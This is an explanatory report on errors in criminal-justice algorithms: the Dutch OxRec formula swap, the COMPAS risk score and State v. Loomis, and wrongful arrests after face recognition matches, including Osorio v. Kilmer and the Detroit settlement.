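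These are percentages of combinations, not of people. In describing its method, the Inspectorate doesn't mention weighting combinations by how often they occur, so a very rare profile seems to count as much as a common one. This matters most for the length of detention. Three of the form's four bands are for six months or longer, where the swap makes the risk too low. Most of the simulated profiles would therefore be of people who had served at least six months, but only about a fifth of the prisoners in the Dutch validation data had.

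The finding that most errors were too low may therefore not hold for real cases. Of the 15,401 people in the validation data, the swap would have raised the risk scores of the 6,329 non-prisoners and lowered those of the 1,962 prisoners who had served six months or more, hurting about three times as many people as it helped. The probation service's current mix of cases may be different, and the drug fault and the omission of mental illness would have lowered scores, but the headline figures probably understate how often defendants were worse off.

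The Inspectorate's "correct" calculation also includes migration background, which the service had good legal reason not to use. Some of the error in the simulation therefore comes from omitting a factor that the service could not lawfully have included. In the worked example, omitting migration background changes the result by one or two percentage points and swapping the formulas changes it by seven, so the swap probably causes most of the larger errors.

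### What probation officers did with the score

A wrong label harms a defendant only if it influences someone. The Inspectorate did not study how OxRec affected officers' advice or how prosecutors and courts weighed that advice. It found 97 published judgments that mentioned the score, but courts publish only some decisions, and a mention does not prove that the score affected the sentence.

There is decent evidence that OxRec influenced probation officers. Their final judgement matched its label in 78 per cent of cases. They might have reached the same view without it, but they saw its result immediately before giving their own conclusion, and had to give reasons if they disagreed. A training podcast told them that their own judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin. Researchers at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam found that the OxRec score and the person's criminal history had the most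 influence on officers' conclusions, though they did not consider the score decisive. Some of the five officers the Inspectorate interviewed said the score sometimes settled doubtful cases.

### A public formula that nobody checked against the code

OxRec is an interpretable model, and its developers had published the formula. This protected nobody, because the software did not follow the published formula, which was its stated function. To notice the difference, someone had to calculate a person's score by hand from their answers and compare it with the percentage on the screen. One such test for a non-prisoner would have revealed the swap. The Inspectorate found that the service did not have enough software tests to catch it.

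Probation officers would have had difficulty noticing the swapped formulas because their screens showed the percentage and the label but not the coefficients, so they could not see which answers had raised a score. The service also used three points-based scores for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences, which showed officers the points for every answer. The inspectors found no errors in how the software calculated those three scores individually. Simpler arithmetic may explain that as well as the visible points do, but an officer who can add up the points has at least a chance of catching a mistake.

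Outsiders examined OxRec, but they could find only the problems that public information revealed. In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck needed only the list of inputs to argue that the neighbourhood score could act as a proxy for ethnicity. The probation service replied that OxRec did not ask about ethnicity and that the neighbourhood score changed the result by only 0 to 2 per cent on average. Such a small effect undermines the case for keeping the score, because under the standards of the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, an agency may use a likely proxy for race or nationality only if it substantially improves the prediction, among other conditions. The Inspectorate found that the service had not met those conditions for either the neighbourhood score or income, and considered the current use of both unlawful. But nobody could have discovered from the published formula that the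 software applied it to the wrong people.

A defendant could have discovered the swap by recalculating the score from the published formula, the coefficients and the thirteen answers the officer had entered, then comparing the result with the percentage in the advisory report. But defendants had no particular reason to check, since a score of 33.5 per cent looks ordinary even when the correct score is 27.8.

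### The pause and the government's answers

The Inspectorate told the boards of the probation organisations about its first findings in July 2025. It thought they should fix the faults as soon as possible or stop using OxRec for the time being, but they warned that stopping would seriously disrupt their work. According to a letter to parliament from the state secretary for justice and security, Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the service corrected the swapped formulas in the autumn of 2025 and paused OxRec on 12 February 2026.

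The letter mentions other adjustments but does not specify whether they included the six-month rule. The swap had accidentally given people detained for less than six months the right formula. If the service fixed only the swap, it would have introduced a new error by giving these people the non-prisoner formula, which underestimates their risk.

During the pause, officers continue to assess the risk of reoffending with a structured questionnaire and their own judgement, and a colleague may check the result. The service intends to bring OxRec back once it has made all the improvements, and has promised to verify the whole implementation first. The state secretary expected to update parliament in the autumn of 2026. The letter does not settle whether the neighbourhood and income questions are discriminatory, but it includes a promise to investigate further.

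The state secretary expressed regret about the wrong labels but wrote in a letter that nobody could now establish whether they had led to different advice, because an officer's judgement cannot be reconstructed afterwards. That is fair, but the service can still recalculate every score and tell the people whose labels were wrong if it has kept the answers, as the Inspectorate's suggestion of using them to re-estimate the formulas implies. New Jersey's Supreme Court ordered something similar for the Alcotest. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid announced no such exercise in the letter.

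### Whether OxRec counts as AI

The probation service told the inspectors that OxRec is not an AI system because it does not keep learning, which would mean that the European Union's AI Act does not apply to it. The Inspectorate disagrees, because the Act's definition says that a system "may" adapt after deployment, which makes adapting optional. The more important condition is that the system infers how to produce its output. The Inspectorate considers that OxRec meets this condition because a program learned its coefficients from records of who had reoffended. By the same reasoning, the three scores for sexual offences are not AI, since people decided how many points each answer would get.

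The Inspectorate's reading fits the wording of the Act better. Oddly, the distinction depends on how someone arrived at the numbers, not on how a wrong number can affect a defendant. The ministry has not conceded the point and writes that the probation service will investigate which of its algorithms the Act covers.

If OxRec is an AI system, the Inspectorate classes it as high-risk, and most of the resulting duties apply from August 2030. The Act also bans predicting from profiling alone whether someone will commit a crime. OxRec resembles this practice at first sight, but the Inspectorate concluded that the ban does not cover it because an officer makes the final assessment and does not rely solely on the profile. Its legality therefore depends on officers exercising real judgement, and the Inspectorate doubted that the service's training and software encouraged this.

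## The COMPAS risk score and what outsiders could infer about it

Anyone with a calculator could have caught the Dutch software's mistake by using the published OxRec formula. American defendants could not check their scores from COMPAS, another tool that predicts reoffending, in the same way because its vendor published the outline of a formula but kept the numbers secret.

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) dates from 1998. Its vendor, Northpointe, later sold it under the name equivant. Prisons, probation services, parole boards and courts have all used it. The weights in its formula come from data, as OxRec's do, but *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) describes it as the product of long sociological research rather than modern machine learning.

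### What the score was built to predict

COMPAS gives separate scores from 1 to 10 for general and violent reoffending. Each score is a rank, not a probability. The vendor's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) explains that the software calculates a raw score and ranks it against a norm group, a reference population of offenders that the agency chooses. Someone who scores 4 looks riskier than about 30 per cent of that group and less risky than about 60 per cent. Scores from 8 to 10 count as high. The same raw score can produce a different rank in another norm group, and the guide warns that a low rank within a very violent group may not mean a low risk.

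According to the guide, Northpointe built the general score to predict a new misdemeanour or felony within two years. Many offences never come to official attention, so researchers count entries in criminal records instead. Blomberg and colleagues (2010), in *Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument*, counted rearrests in Broward County, Florida. Two large Michigan studies listed in the guide counted convictions.

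Rearrest is a proxy target for reoffending that misses people who reoffend without getting caught and includes people the police wrongly arrest. Suppose that 40 out of 100 people released into each of two neighbourhoods commit a new offence. Police patrol the first neighbourhood more heavily and arrest 20 of the 40 there, but only 10 in the second. People in the first neighbourhood look twice as risky, although they reoffended at the same rate. A formula that ignores neighbourhood can still pick up this difference through earlier arrests, which are also likely to be more common where police patrol more. A validation study that counts rearrests would then rate the formula as more accurate for making this mistake.

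A score that predicts rearrest for any offence can also hide differences between offences. New York's Division of Criminal Justice Services (DCJS) found that COMPAS substantially overestimated the chance of any rearrest in certain vehicle and traffic cases, and somewhat underestimated it in certain penal-law cases. DCJS reminded probation staff that the general score estimates the risk of rearrest for any offence, not for a particular type.

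### The part of the formula that Northpointe published

The guide gives a formula for the violence score. It writes every weight simply as w, and numbering the weights makes it easier to read:

raw score = −(w1 × age) − (w2 × age at first arrest) + (w3 × history of violence) + (w4 × vocational and educational problems) + (w5 × history of noncompliance)

The last three inputs are subscales, which the software calculates from groups of answers on a questionnaire. Northpointe based each input's weight on how strongly that input was associated with new violent offences in its data. It did not publish the weights or how the answers combine into subscales.

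The guide describes an imaginary man of 51 who was first arrested at 33 and has five arrests for assault, weapons and similar offences. His violence score is 3. If he were 25 and had been first arrested at 16, it would be 8. A probation officer can learn from this example that age strongly affects the score, and that a low score does not rule out a history of violence. But the example changes both ages at once, so the officer cannot tell how much each contributed to the five-point difference.

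### *State v. Loomis*

Wisconsin prosecutors believed Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, and pleaded guilty only to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high-risk on all three of its scales, including one for the period before trial. His presentence report warned that the scores were not intended to determine the severity of a sentence or whether someone goes to prison. The judge nevertheless cited the assessment, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record when he ruled out probation. He imposed a total of six years in prison and five years of supervision.

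Loomis argued that using the score had violated his right to due process. According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), he objected that he could not check the score's accuracy because the method was secret, that his score was based on data about groups, and that it took his sex into account.

Loomis supported his first objection with cases in which judges had withheld all or part of a presentence report from the defence. The court found the comparison imperfect because Loomis had the same copy of the assessment as the judge. It listed 21 questions and answers about his record, including 12 earlier arrests. He could check those answers and argue that other evidence showed the scores were wrong. The court accepted that he could not see how the program turned answers into scores.

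Loomis could therefore check some of the facts used in the calculation but not the weights, although both are decision premises. Checking the answers can catch a clerk's mistake, but it would not have caught the swapped Dutch formulas.

The dispute over how COMPAS used sex shows how little anyone in the courtroom knew about the program. Loomis said it treated being male as a risk factor. The State said it assessed everyone in the same way and then compared men with men and women with women. The first method would count against a man. The second would give him a lower risk ranking than a woman with the same raw score, if men tend to have higher raw scores. The vendor's guide supports the State, since it describes single-sex norm groups and its violence formula contains no term for sex. The court did not decide who was right, but it still held that using gender promoted accuracy.

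On the objection about group data, the court reasoned that a score can help a judge reach an individual sentence if other factors support it. Judges may consider COMPAS but must not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also cannot be the determining factor in whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community. Judges must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Every presentence report with a COMPAS score must carry these warnings:

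- The vendor has kept the weighting of factors secret.
- The scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
- Nobody has yet completed a validation study on a Wisconsin population.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections staff, not for sentencing.

The court expected these warnings to change as new research appeared. They give a judge good reasons for caution, but they don't help the judge tell whether a particular score is too high or too low. The limits on use are also hard to enforce, because a judge who decides that someone cannot be supervised safely in the community has nearly decided to send that person to prison.

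The court upheld the sentence, partly because the sentencing judge later said he would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. That is plausible, since Loomis had a poor record on supervision, but nobody can test it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the outcome but called the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS "a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked both lawyers how the tool worked and received few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief about it, but the court refused without giving a reason.

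The US Supreme Court asked the US solicitor general for his views on the case and then declined to hear it, according to the law blog Written Description (2017). That left the Wisconsin ruling in place without endorsing its reasoning.

### The wrong answer on Glenn Rodríguez's form

The Wisconsin court put some weight on a defendant's chance to check the answers. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner seeking parole, found a wrong answer in his assessment. According to Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017), the employee who completed it had ticked "yes" instead of "no". Rudin and colleagues write that Rodríguez noticed the error only after the parole board had denied him parole, and that he could not get the decision changed because he could not show that the error had affected his score.

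Washington Monthly gives a different account of what Rodríguez could prove. He had been in prison so long that he knew inmates with similar backgrounds, and some of them showed him their COMPAS results. He said one man's answers were all the same as his except for question 19. The magazine reports that he used such comparisons to show that the error mattered. Comparing the two men's results came close to changing one input and holding the others constant. But it depended on finding an inmate whose answers nearly matched his, and a difference in age between the two men could have distorted the comparison.

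Anyone with access to the software could have settled the question by entering the correct answer and recalculating the score, without Northpointe disclosing any weights.

A better score might not have got him released. The Vera Institute's *Toward a Fairer Parole Process* reviewed a non-representative sample of 168 transcripts of parole denials in New York. In 85 per cent of them, the person had a low COMPAS score for violence and arrest. A prisoner may therefore need to know how much the board relied on the score as well as how the software calculated it.

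### Reconstructing the score from Florida records

Rudin and colleagues tried to work out part of the formula from outside, using records on Broward County defendants that ProPublica had published and probation data from the court clerk. These sources gave them raw scores, ages and much of each person's criminal record, but no answers about work, education or drug use.

The researchers reasoned that every input except the two ages should only raise the score. At any given age, the lowest score should therefore belong to someone with no earlier record and no other risk factors, whose current arrest was their first. They plotted everyone's raw score against age and looked at the lower edge of the points. If the published formula was right, each extra year would subtract the same amount, so the edge would be a straight line.

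The edge was curved for both scores. In the general score, each year of age subtracted about 0.056 up to 33, 0.032 from 33 to 50, and 0.021 after that. The middle ranks in the guide's national norm group are 0.2 apart, so ageing from 20 to 30 would lower a general score in that range by almost three ranks, and ageing from 55 to 65 by about one. The violence score curved more sharply, with each year subtracting 0.205 up to about 22 and 0.025 after 48. The researchers concluded that COMPAS did not seem to match its own documentation, which calls both scales linear equations.

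They then subtracted the age curve and tried to predict the rest of each score from the person's criminal record. Even with flexible machine-learning methods, the predictions were surprisingly poor, given that the vendor's guide names criminal history among the main factors. The researchers could not tell why. The public records may have differed from what staff entered, the scores may have been calculated inconsistently, or the rest of the score may have depended mostly on answers about work and drugs that the researchers did not have.

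They also found people with long or serious records who had the lowest possible score, 1, and argued that this should be possible only if someone had entered the data wrongly or left something out. That seems too strong, because the guide's imaginary 51-year-old has a long record of violence and still scores only 3, due to his age and lack of other problems. It is still reasonable to suspect data errors behind a score of 1, but the public records do not prove them.

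### Why the same records fit several formulas

An invented example shows why the curved edge does not settle how age enters the formula. Suppose these are the lowest raw scores at three ages, and an outsider considers two formulas that could have produced them:

| Age | Lowest score | Formula A | Formula B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −1.0 | −1.0 for age | −1.3 for age, +0.3 for having no steady job |
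| 30 | −1.6 | −1.6 for age | −1.6 for age |
| 40 | −1.9 | −1.9 for age | −1.9 for age |

In formula A, the effect of age is curved and employment does not matter. Formula B is linear, so each year of age subtracts exactly 0.03, and the curve appears only because none of the 20-year-olds in the data has a steady job. Both formulas fit the data perfectly, but finding a job would lower the 20-year-old's score under B and do nothing under A. An outsider whose records do not mention jobs cannot choose between them.

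Rudin and colleagues avoid this problem only if their data contain, at most ages, someone with the lowest possible value on every subscale. This seemed to hold for the parts of the criminal record they could check, but they could not check it for work or education. They fitted the general curve to 100 people and the violence curve to 92, spread across all ages, so the data could plausibly have too few young people with good jobs and qualifications. The curve may well be real, but they present it as a conjecture and acknowledge that only the designers of COMPAS could confirm it.

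A defence lawyer can use a conjecture like this to decide what to ask the vendor, but it cannot establish a decision premise, because the lawyer still can't tell a court how many points the client's age added.

### What error rates leave open

The Broward records are best known for a dispute about race. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reported that black defendants were twice as likely as white defendants to be misclassified as at higher risk of violent reoffending. Northpointe disputed the claim of racial bias and used a different definition of fairness.

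Even if everyone accepted those error rates, they would not show why the software produced them. Rudin and colleagues found that a simple model using only age was as "unfair" as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. Black defendants in the data tended to be younger, so a formula that treats youth as risky will wrongly flag more of them. The unequal error rates could therefore come from age, from a proxy for race such as unemployment, or from some mixture. They may be a good reason not to use a tool whatever their cause, but a defendant who wants to contest a score needs to know the cause.

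ProPublica tried to separate these causes by adjusting for age, gender, earlier crimes and later reoffending. It found that black defendants were 45 per cent more likely to get a higher general score. Rudin and colleagues object that this calculation assumed a straight-line effect of age. If the true effect is curved, some of it can show up as an effect of race. When they subtracted the age curve from the scores and modelled what remained, adding race barely improved the predictions. With one method, the typical error for the general score fell only from 0.533 to 0.524.

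They infer that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history. But their inference has the same weakness as ProPublica's, because a model can predict scores well without using the inputs COMPAS uses. Their models also lacked the answers about work and education, which they expected to be highly correlated with race.

Useful predictions may not have required a model that outsiders had to guess about. Rudin and colleagues cite several studies, some using the Broward data, in which interpretable models based on age and past crimes predicted reoffending as accurately as complex ones. Some of these models were simple enough for a judge to memorise. Abrahamson's opinion in *Loomis* cites a similar finding that sex, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests predicted new arrests as well as COMPAS did. A defendant could check those four facts and,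 if the weights were public, the calculation.

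## Face recognition: a similarity score used as an identification

A defendant who knew the weights in COMPAS could recalculate his score and see how much his age had added, but he would learn almost nothing from the weights of a face recognition system. Face recognition is AI in the strict sense, because it uses a neural network trained on large collections of photographs. Police use it to identify unknown faces, and vendors and police departments often describe its output as an investigative lead. Yet by June 2026, police in the United States had arrested the wrong person after a false match in 15 known cases, according to the ACLU of Florida's *Florida man sues police over wrongful arrest*.

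### From two photographs to one number

The software finds the face in a photograph and usually rotates and scales it so that the eyes sit in a standard position. A neural network then turns the face into a list of numbers, often several hundred, called a *template*. During training, developers adjust the network's weights until two photographs of the same person produce similar lists and photographs of different people produce dissimilar ones.

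A common way to compare two lists, a and b, is cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies each number in one list by its counterpart in the other and adds the results. The bottom corrects for the lengths of the lists. Suppose each template has only two numbers, and the culprit's is (0.6, 0.8), Adam's is (0.8, 0.6) and Ben's is (1, 0). All three have length 1, so the bottom is 1 and the similarity between the culprit and Adam is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. For Ben it is 0.6.

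Some systems return every stored face that scores above a *threshold*. If the threshold is 0.9, the police get Adam's name and not Ben's. Others rank all the stored faces and return the top 20 or so. A ranking without a threshold always produces candidates, even when nobody in the database looks much like the culprit.

No number in a template has to represent a particular feature, such as a jaw, a nose or a scar. The network may respond to a scar, but the effect can be spread over many numbers that also change with lighting, age and the angle of the head. WUWF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful arrest* (2026) reports that in 2023 Robert Dillon, a Florida man whom police suspected of trying to lure a child out of a McDonald's, told an officer by phone that he had a scar running from his hairline to his nose. A human examiner who required scars to match could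 have ruled him out if the picture of the culprit was sharp enough, but a face recognition network need not contain any such rule.

A defendant who asks which facial features matched may be asking for a reason that does not exist. He can still establish what else the decision relied on, such as which photograph the police submitted, which faces the software searched and what similarity threshold it used.

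Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* describes a brief in which the ACLU and the Innocence Project explain that a similarity score measures how alike two faces appear. The score is not the probability that two photographs show the same person, so the 93 per cent match that a police report gave for Dillon did not mean there was a 7 per cent chance that he was the wrong man. The same article reports that a former guard at a casino in Reno, Nevada, swore that he received up to a dozen false alerts a day with similarity scores of 100 per cent. The casino's security director put the false-positive rate at around 10 per cent and the guard put it closer to 50, so on either figure a match with a high score was far from certain.

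The brief also argues that different algorithms may return very different similarity scores. Biometric Update objects that test results diverge that much only when an algorithm is relatively inaccurate. The two claims may be about different things, because good algorithms can agree on which faces look most alike while their vendors use different scales. A score of 93 from one product therefore has no fixed equivalent in another.

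### What a heat map can establish

Developers can produce a heat map that colours each part of a face by how much it affected the score. One method covers part of the photograph with a grey patch, recalculates the similarity and repeats this across the face. Suppose a candidate scores 0.71 and the threshold is 0.60. Covering the eyes lowers the score to 0.52, and covering the jaw lowers it to 0.69. The map would show the eyes in a strong colour and the jaw in a faint one.

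This does establish that the candidate would not have been on the list without the area around the eyes. A heat map could also expose an obvious fault, such as a network that responds to a hood or to the wall behind the suspect.

But the map does not show whether the network responded to the shape of the eyes, the distance between them or a shadow. Part of the drop may come from the patch itself, since the network probably never saw faces with grey squares in training. Two strangers with similar eyes could produce the same map as two photographs of one man, so the map cannot show that a match is right. A juror could easily mistake a bright area over the eyes for an examiner's reasoning.

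### How a large database produces lookalikes

The *false match rate* is the share of comparisons between different people that score above the threshold. If it is one in a million and the police search 10 million stored faces, the search will return about 10 wrong candidates. If the culprit is in the database and also scores above the threshold, the list will have about 11 names, and a name picked at random has a 9 per cent chance of being his. He will often rank near the top, so the police can do better than pick at random. If he is not in the database, every candidate is wrong, however high the scores.

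The size of the database matters a lot, even if the software stays the same:

| Stored faces | Expected wrong candidates | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 0.25 | 22% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | over 99.99% |

These figures assume that the comparisons are independent and that the error rate is the same for everyone, but error rates differ between demographic groups. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found that many algorithms had false match rates 10 to 100 times higher for some groups than for others when comparing pairs of photographs. Suppose the rate for people of the suspect's age, sex and ethnicity is ten times the rate in the example, and they make up a million of the 10 million faces. That group alone would produce 10 wrong candidates.

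A larger database is more likely to contain the culprit, but it is also more likely to contain a stranger who looks very much like him, and to bring in people with no connection to the place where the crime happened. Dillon lived about 300 miles from the McDonald's. Yu and Wessler, in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, describe Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma whom police arrested on a warrant from Maryland, where she had never been. A detective who starts with people who were near a crime has some evidence that they had the opportunity to commit it before comparing any faces, but a detective who starts with a search of millions does not.

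### Laboratory accuracy and poor photographs

NIST continually tests face recognition algorithms that developers submit. In its 2019 report on searches, the best algorithms failed to rank the right person first only about once in 1,000 searches, using good portrait photographs and a database of 12 million people. The leading algorithms have since become more accurate.

That result counts only searches for people who were in the database, so it measures how often the software misses someone it could have found. It is little guide to what happens when the culprit is absent. The photographs were also much better than many that police submit. The image from a crime is called the *probe*, and a poor one contains less information that the network can use.

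Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026) reports that, according to Dillon's lawsuit, an officer watched the McDonald's footage and photographed the screen with his phone instead of taking a copy. An investigator then searched with these low-resolution photographs, in which the man's face was turned away and partly in shadow. As an invented example, a clear photograph of the culprit might score 0.85 against his own stored picture and 0.55 against the most similar stranger's. A blurred one might score 0.62 and 0.64, so the stranger would rank first.

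Aman Bhatta and colleagues found that blurring the probe image or reducing its resolution can significantly increase false positive identifications in one-to-many searches, in a study cited by NACDL (2026), an association of American criminal defence lawyers. A laboratory error rate for good portraits therefore doesn't apply to a phone photograph of a screen. To estimate the risk in Dillon's case, a tester would need to degrade photographs of known people in the same way and run them against the same database, including photographs of people who are not in it.

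After two men attacked a security guard at a St. Louis light-rail station in 2020, a police investigator submitted a worse image. The grainy picture showed one of the men from above, with a hood over part of his forehead and a medical mask over part of his face. Biometric Update's *Amazon Rekognition faces scrutiny in false arrest lawsuit* reports a warning in the system's manual that it needed a high-quality image to return likely candidates. The search covered more than 250,000 mug shots and returned several people, including Christopher Gatlin, whom nothing had previously linked to the attack.

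### How a lead turns into proof

Police usually look for a second piece of evidence before they arrest someone, and they often get it by showing the candidate's photograph to a witness. The witness's choice may not be independent confirmation, because the software chose the candidate for his resemblance to the culprit, and a witness who remembers the culprit's face fairly well may pick him for the same reason. If the other people in the line-up are there only as fillers, the software's candidate may be the one who looks most like the culprit, even if he is innocent.

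The St. Louis guard had suffered a brain injury and repeatedly told police he could not remember his attackers. At the line-up he first leaned towards another man, then wavered. After an officer encouraged him to consider complexion and clothing, he chose Gatlin, who could not pay a $75,000 bond and spent about 17 months in jail. A judge threw out the identification in February 2024 after the defence obtained a recording of the line-up, and the charges ended the next month. Without the recording, the prosecution would have had an eyewitness, and the jury might never have learned how weak the guard's identification was.

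Gatlin has since sued Amazon over Rekognition, the software he says police used. Amazon told Biometric Update that its terms forbid police to use Rekognition's face comparison feature in criminal investigations, and that it did not know how the St. Louis police had used the software. If police did use that feature on Gatlin, Amazon's stated function for it excluded that use.

Dillon's arrest also rested partly on a line-up, in which a restaurant employee picked his photograph, and police then obtained a warrant. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that police substituted the software for an investigation. They had other leads, because the manager had called the suspect a regular customer and the suspect had collected an order placed in advance, so there may have been an account with a name and a payment card. The lawsuit claims that police never asked for those records. An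 officer did search licence-plate readers and found no sign of Dillon's vehicles in Jacksonville Beach around the time of the crime. Prosecutors dropped the case after his lawyer showed that he had been at work. These are one side's allegations, but the most damaging ones are easy to check against police records.

A police officer in Reno gave a casino's face recognition match more weight than a driving licence. The system had matched Jason Killinger with a man the casino had banned, but Killinger had a valid licence in his own name. The officer arrested him and suggested that an employee of the state's motor vehicle department might have conspired to give him a false identity. Once the officer believed the match, even good evidence against it could look like part of a fraud. A detective later compared Killinger with body-camera footage of the banned man and saw that they were different people.

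Police can also omit the search from the documents a judge reads. In the Ohio case *State v. Tolbert*, a vendor had described its results as leads only, but police did not mention the search when they applied for a warrant. The trial judge suppressed the resulting evidence, according to Biometric Update's *Ohio case could redefine legal standards for police use of facial recognition*. Such omissions make the count of 15 wrongful arrests a minimum, since defendants who never learn of the search have no reason to report a false match.

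### *Osorio v. Kilmer*

A federal court in Kentucky considered a particularly plain example in November 2026. *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, an article on the legal news site Diario Judicial, describes the opinion in detail. On 30 August 2024 a man tried to cash a suspicious cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky, using a Texas driving licence that the cashier thought was fake. The bank's cameras had an unobstructed view of his face, so the problem was not a poor image, which might explain Dillon's false match.

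Detective Ryan Kilmer submitted a still to a face recognition system, which linked it to a mug shot of Alain Vizcay Osorio and to a Facebook profile under a different name. Kilmer decided that the profile was also Osorio's, for reasons that do not appear in the record. In the images in the case, Osorio and the man at the bank are both Black men with facial hair, but their head shapes, features, haircuts and complexions differ.

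The Florence police department's policy described face recognition as a source of guidance that could not establish probable cause without further investigation. Kilmer's sworn complaint said that he had found the mug shot with investigative tools, compared it with the video and concluded that the two men matched. It did not mention AI. Police arrested Osorio, a Nebraska resident, in Florida on 9 January 2025. He was extradited to Kentucky and held until he got bail on 24 January. A grand jury indicted him in March. In May prosecutors dropped the charges permanently because he had shown that he was at work in Nebraska when the man presented the cheque.

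Osorio sued Kilmer for false arrest and malicious prosecution. Kilmer asked Judge S. Chad Meredith to decide the case on the written claims alone, before either side gathered evidence. A warrant normally protects an officer from a false arrest claim, unless the officer knowingly or recklessly misled the judge who issued it. Meredith found that Osorio had adequately alleged that Kilmer did so. Only the reference to investigative tools and the supposed match connected Osorio to the bank, and Kilmer had notice from the department's policy that he could not rely on AI alone. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes Meredith as finding "good reason" to think a fuller account would have prevented the warrant.

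Kilmer relied on an earlier ruling that an officer does not make an unlawful arrest merely by failing to verify information. Meredith found that case different because the officer in it had used an FBI file and was not accused of misleading anyone. He reasoned that failing to check the FBI's work differs from doing nothing to corroborate an AI result.

Kilmer also claimed qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated a clearly established right. No earlier case had established that an officer may not base probable cause on face recognition alone. Meredith thought two precedents, on unreliable evidence and on recklessly false statements, were close enough to establish the right, and that the violation was obvious even without them. He imagined a detective who asks a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers, about each person on the street and then tells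 a judge he used investigative tools. Meredith accepted that face recognition is probably more reliable, but saw little difference in principle between trusting it without question and trusting the toy in the same way.

The comparison understates the accuracy of the software, which can be very good with a clear photograph. It works better as a criticism of the complaint, because the judge who issued the warrant could not tell from the words "investigative tools" whether the tool was any good or how it had selected Osorio.

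The department had described the software's limits correctly and the detective allegedly ignored them, so Osorio did not face the problem of an officer who honestly repeats a vendor's false description. If a department had no such policy, a plaintiff would have less to rely on, although Meredith's reasoning about obvious violations does not depend on one.

The ruling is limited in other ways. Meredith had to accept Osorio's allegations as true at this stage, and Kilmer, who denies wrongdoing, could still obtain immunity if the evidence supports a different account. A federal trial judge's opinion does not bind other courts. This opinion concerns an arrest with no corroboration, so it does not settle how much corroboration is enough. Officers in a case like Dillon's can point to the witness who picked his photograph. If courts count a line-up prompted by the software as corroboration, the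 rule in *Osorio* will protect few people. Meredith allowed the lawsuit to continue, gave Kilmer 14 days to answer the amended complaint and set a hearing on the timetable for 19 November.

### What the defence may learn, and what Detroit agreed to stop

Osorio sued after prosecutors had dropped his case, but a defendant who still faces trial needs information earlier. A New Jersey appeal court considered that need in *State v. Arteaga* (2023). Police investigating a shop robbery had sent footage to a state intelligence centre, which found no match. They then sent it to the New York City police, where a detective selected a still image and found that Francisco Arteaga was a possible match. Witnesses later picked him out from photographs.

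The defence asked for the name of the software, its source code and error rates, the image submitted, any edits to it, the list of candidates and details of the analyst's work. The trial judge refused, but the appeal court reversed that decision, reasoning that the technology was new and untested in the state's courts and that the defence had to see the information before it could show how it would help. The appeal court did not decide whether the match was reliable.

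When nobody can interpret a network, the search records are probably more useful than the source code. The candidate list could show that another man scored higher than Arteaga, or that the top scores were almost equal. The edits could show that an analyst had changed the culprit's face in the image. An expert with access to the system could also repeat the search with another frame of the video and see whether Arteaga still appeared. None of these tests requires an explanation of why the network scored two faces as similar. Fan would also have defendants told about the search before trial, in time to challenge it, and have experts explain to jurors how such identifications can fail.

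Detroit addressed an earlier stage in its 2024 settlement with Robert Williams. *The Face of Criminality* (Jones, 2026) describes how police took Williams from his home in front of his family in January 2020 and held him overnight, after software wrongly matched him with a man in a shop's surveillance footage. A security contractor who had seen only the footage had picked him from a line-up.

Under the settlement, Detroit police may not arrest someone solely because of a face recognition result, or because of a line-up that directly follows one. They may not put a candidate in a line-up without independent and reliable evidence connecting that person to the crime. The city also agreed to train officers and to review cases since 2017 in which police used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. A court can enforce the agreement for four years.

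The restriction on line-ups goes beyond what Meredith had to decide. It would have kept Gatlin out of the line-up, because no other evidence pointed to him. Police will sometimes have the right candidate and a witness who could recognise him, but will have to find other evidence before holding a line-up. That seems a reasonable drawback given how little a prompted identification adds. But the settlement applies only to Detroit. In New Jersey, a legislative committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of matches in arrest warrants, ID Tech reports.

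### Live cameras in London

Most of the American arrests began when police compared a picture of an unknown person from a crime with a large database that might not contain the culprit. London's Metropolitan Police also use live face recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist of people the force is already looking for. Most passers-by are not on the list, so the correct result is usually no match. When the system gives an alert, the person is nearby and can show identification, so officers can catch a mistake in minutes. If a database search selects the wrong person, that person may not find out until police arrive with a warrant.

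Shaun Thompson, who works to keep teenagers away from knife crime, walked past a face recognition camera near London Bridge station in February 2024. Officers told him he was a wanted man, tried to take his fingerprints and held him for about 30 minutes. Ball (2026), in *Britain's Facial Recognition Boom Runs on Police Policy, Not Statute*, reports that the system had confused him with his brother. Brothers often look alike, so the high score may have accurately measured their similarity even though the identification was wrong.

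Ball writes that photographs of Thompson's passport satisfied the officers, but Thompson says his bank cards and passport did not convince them that the technology was wrong.

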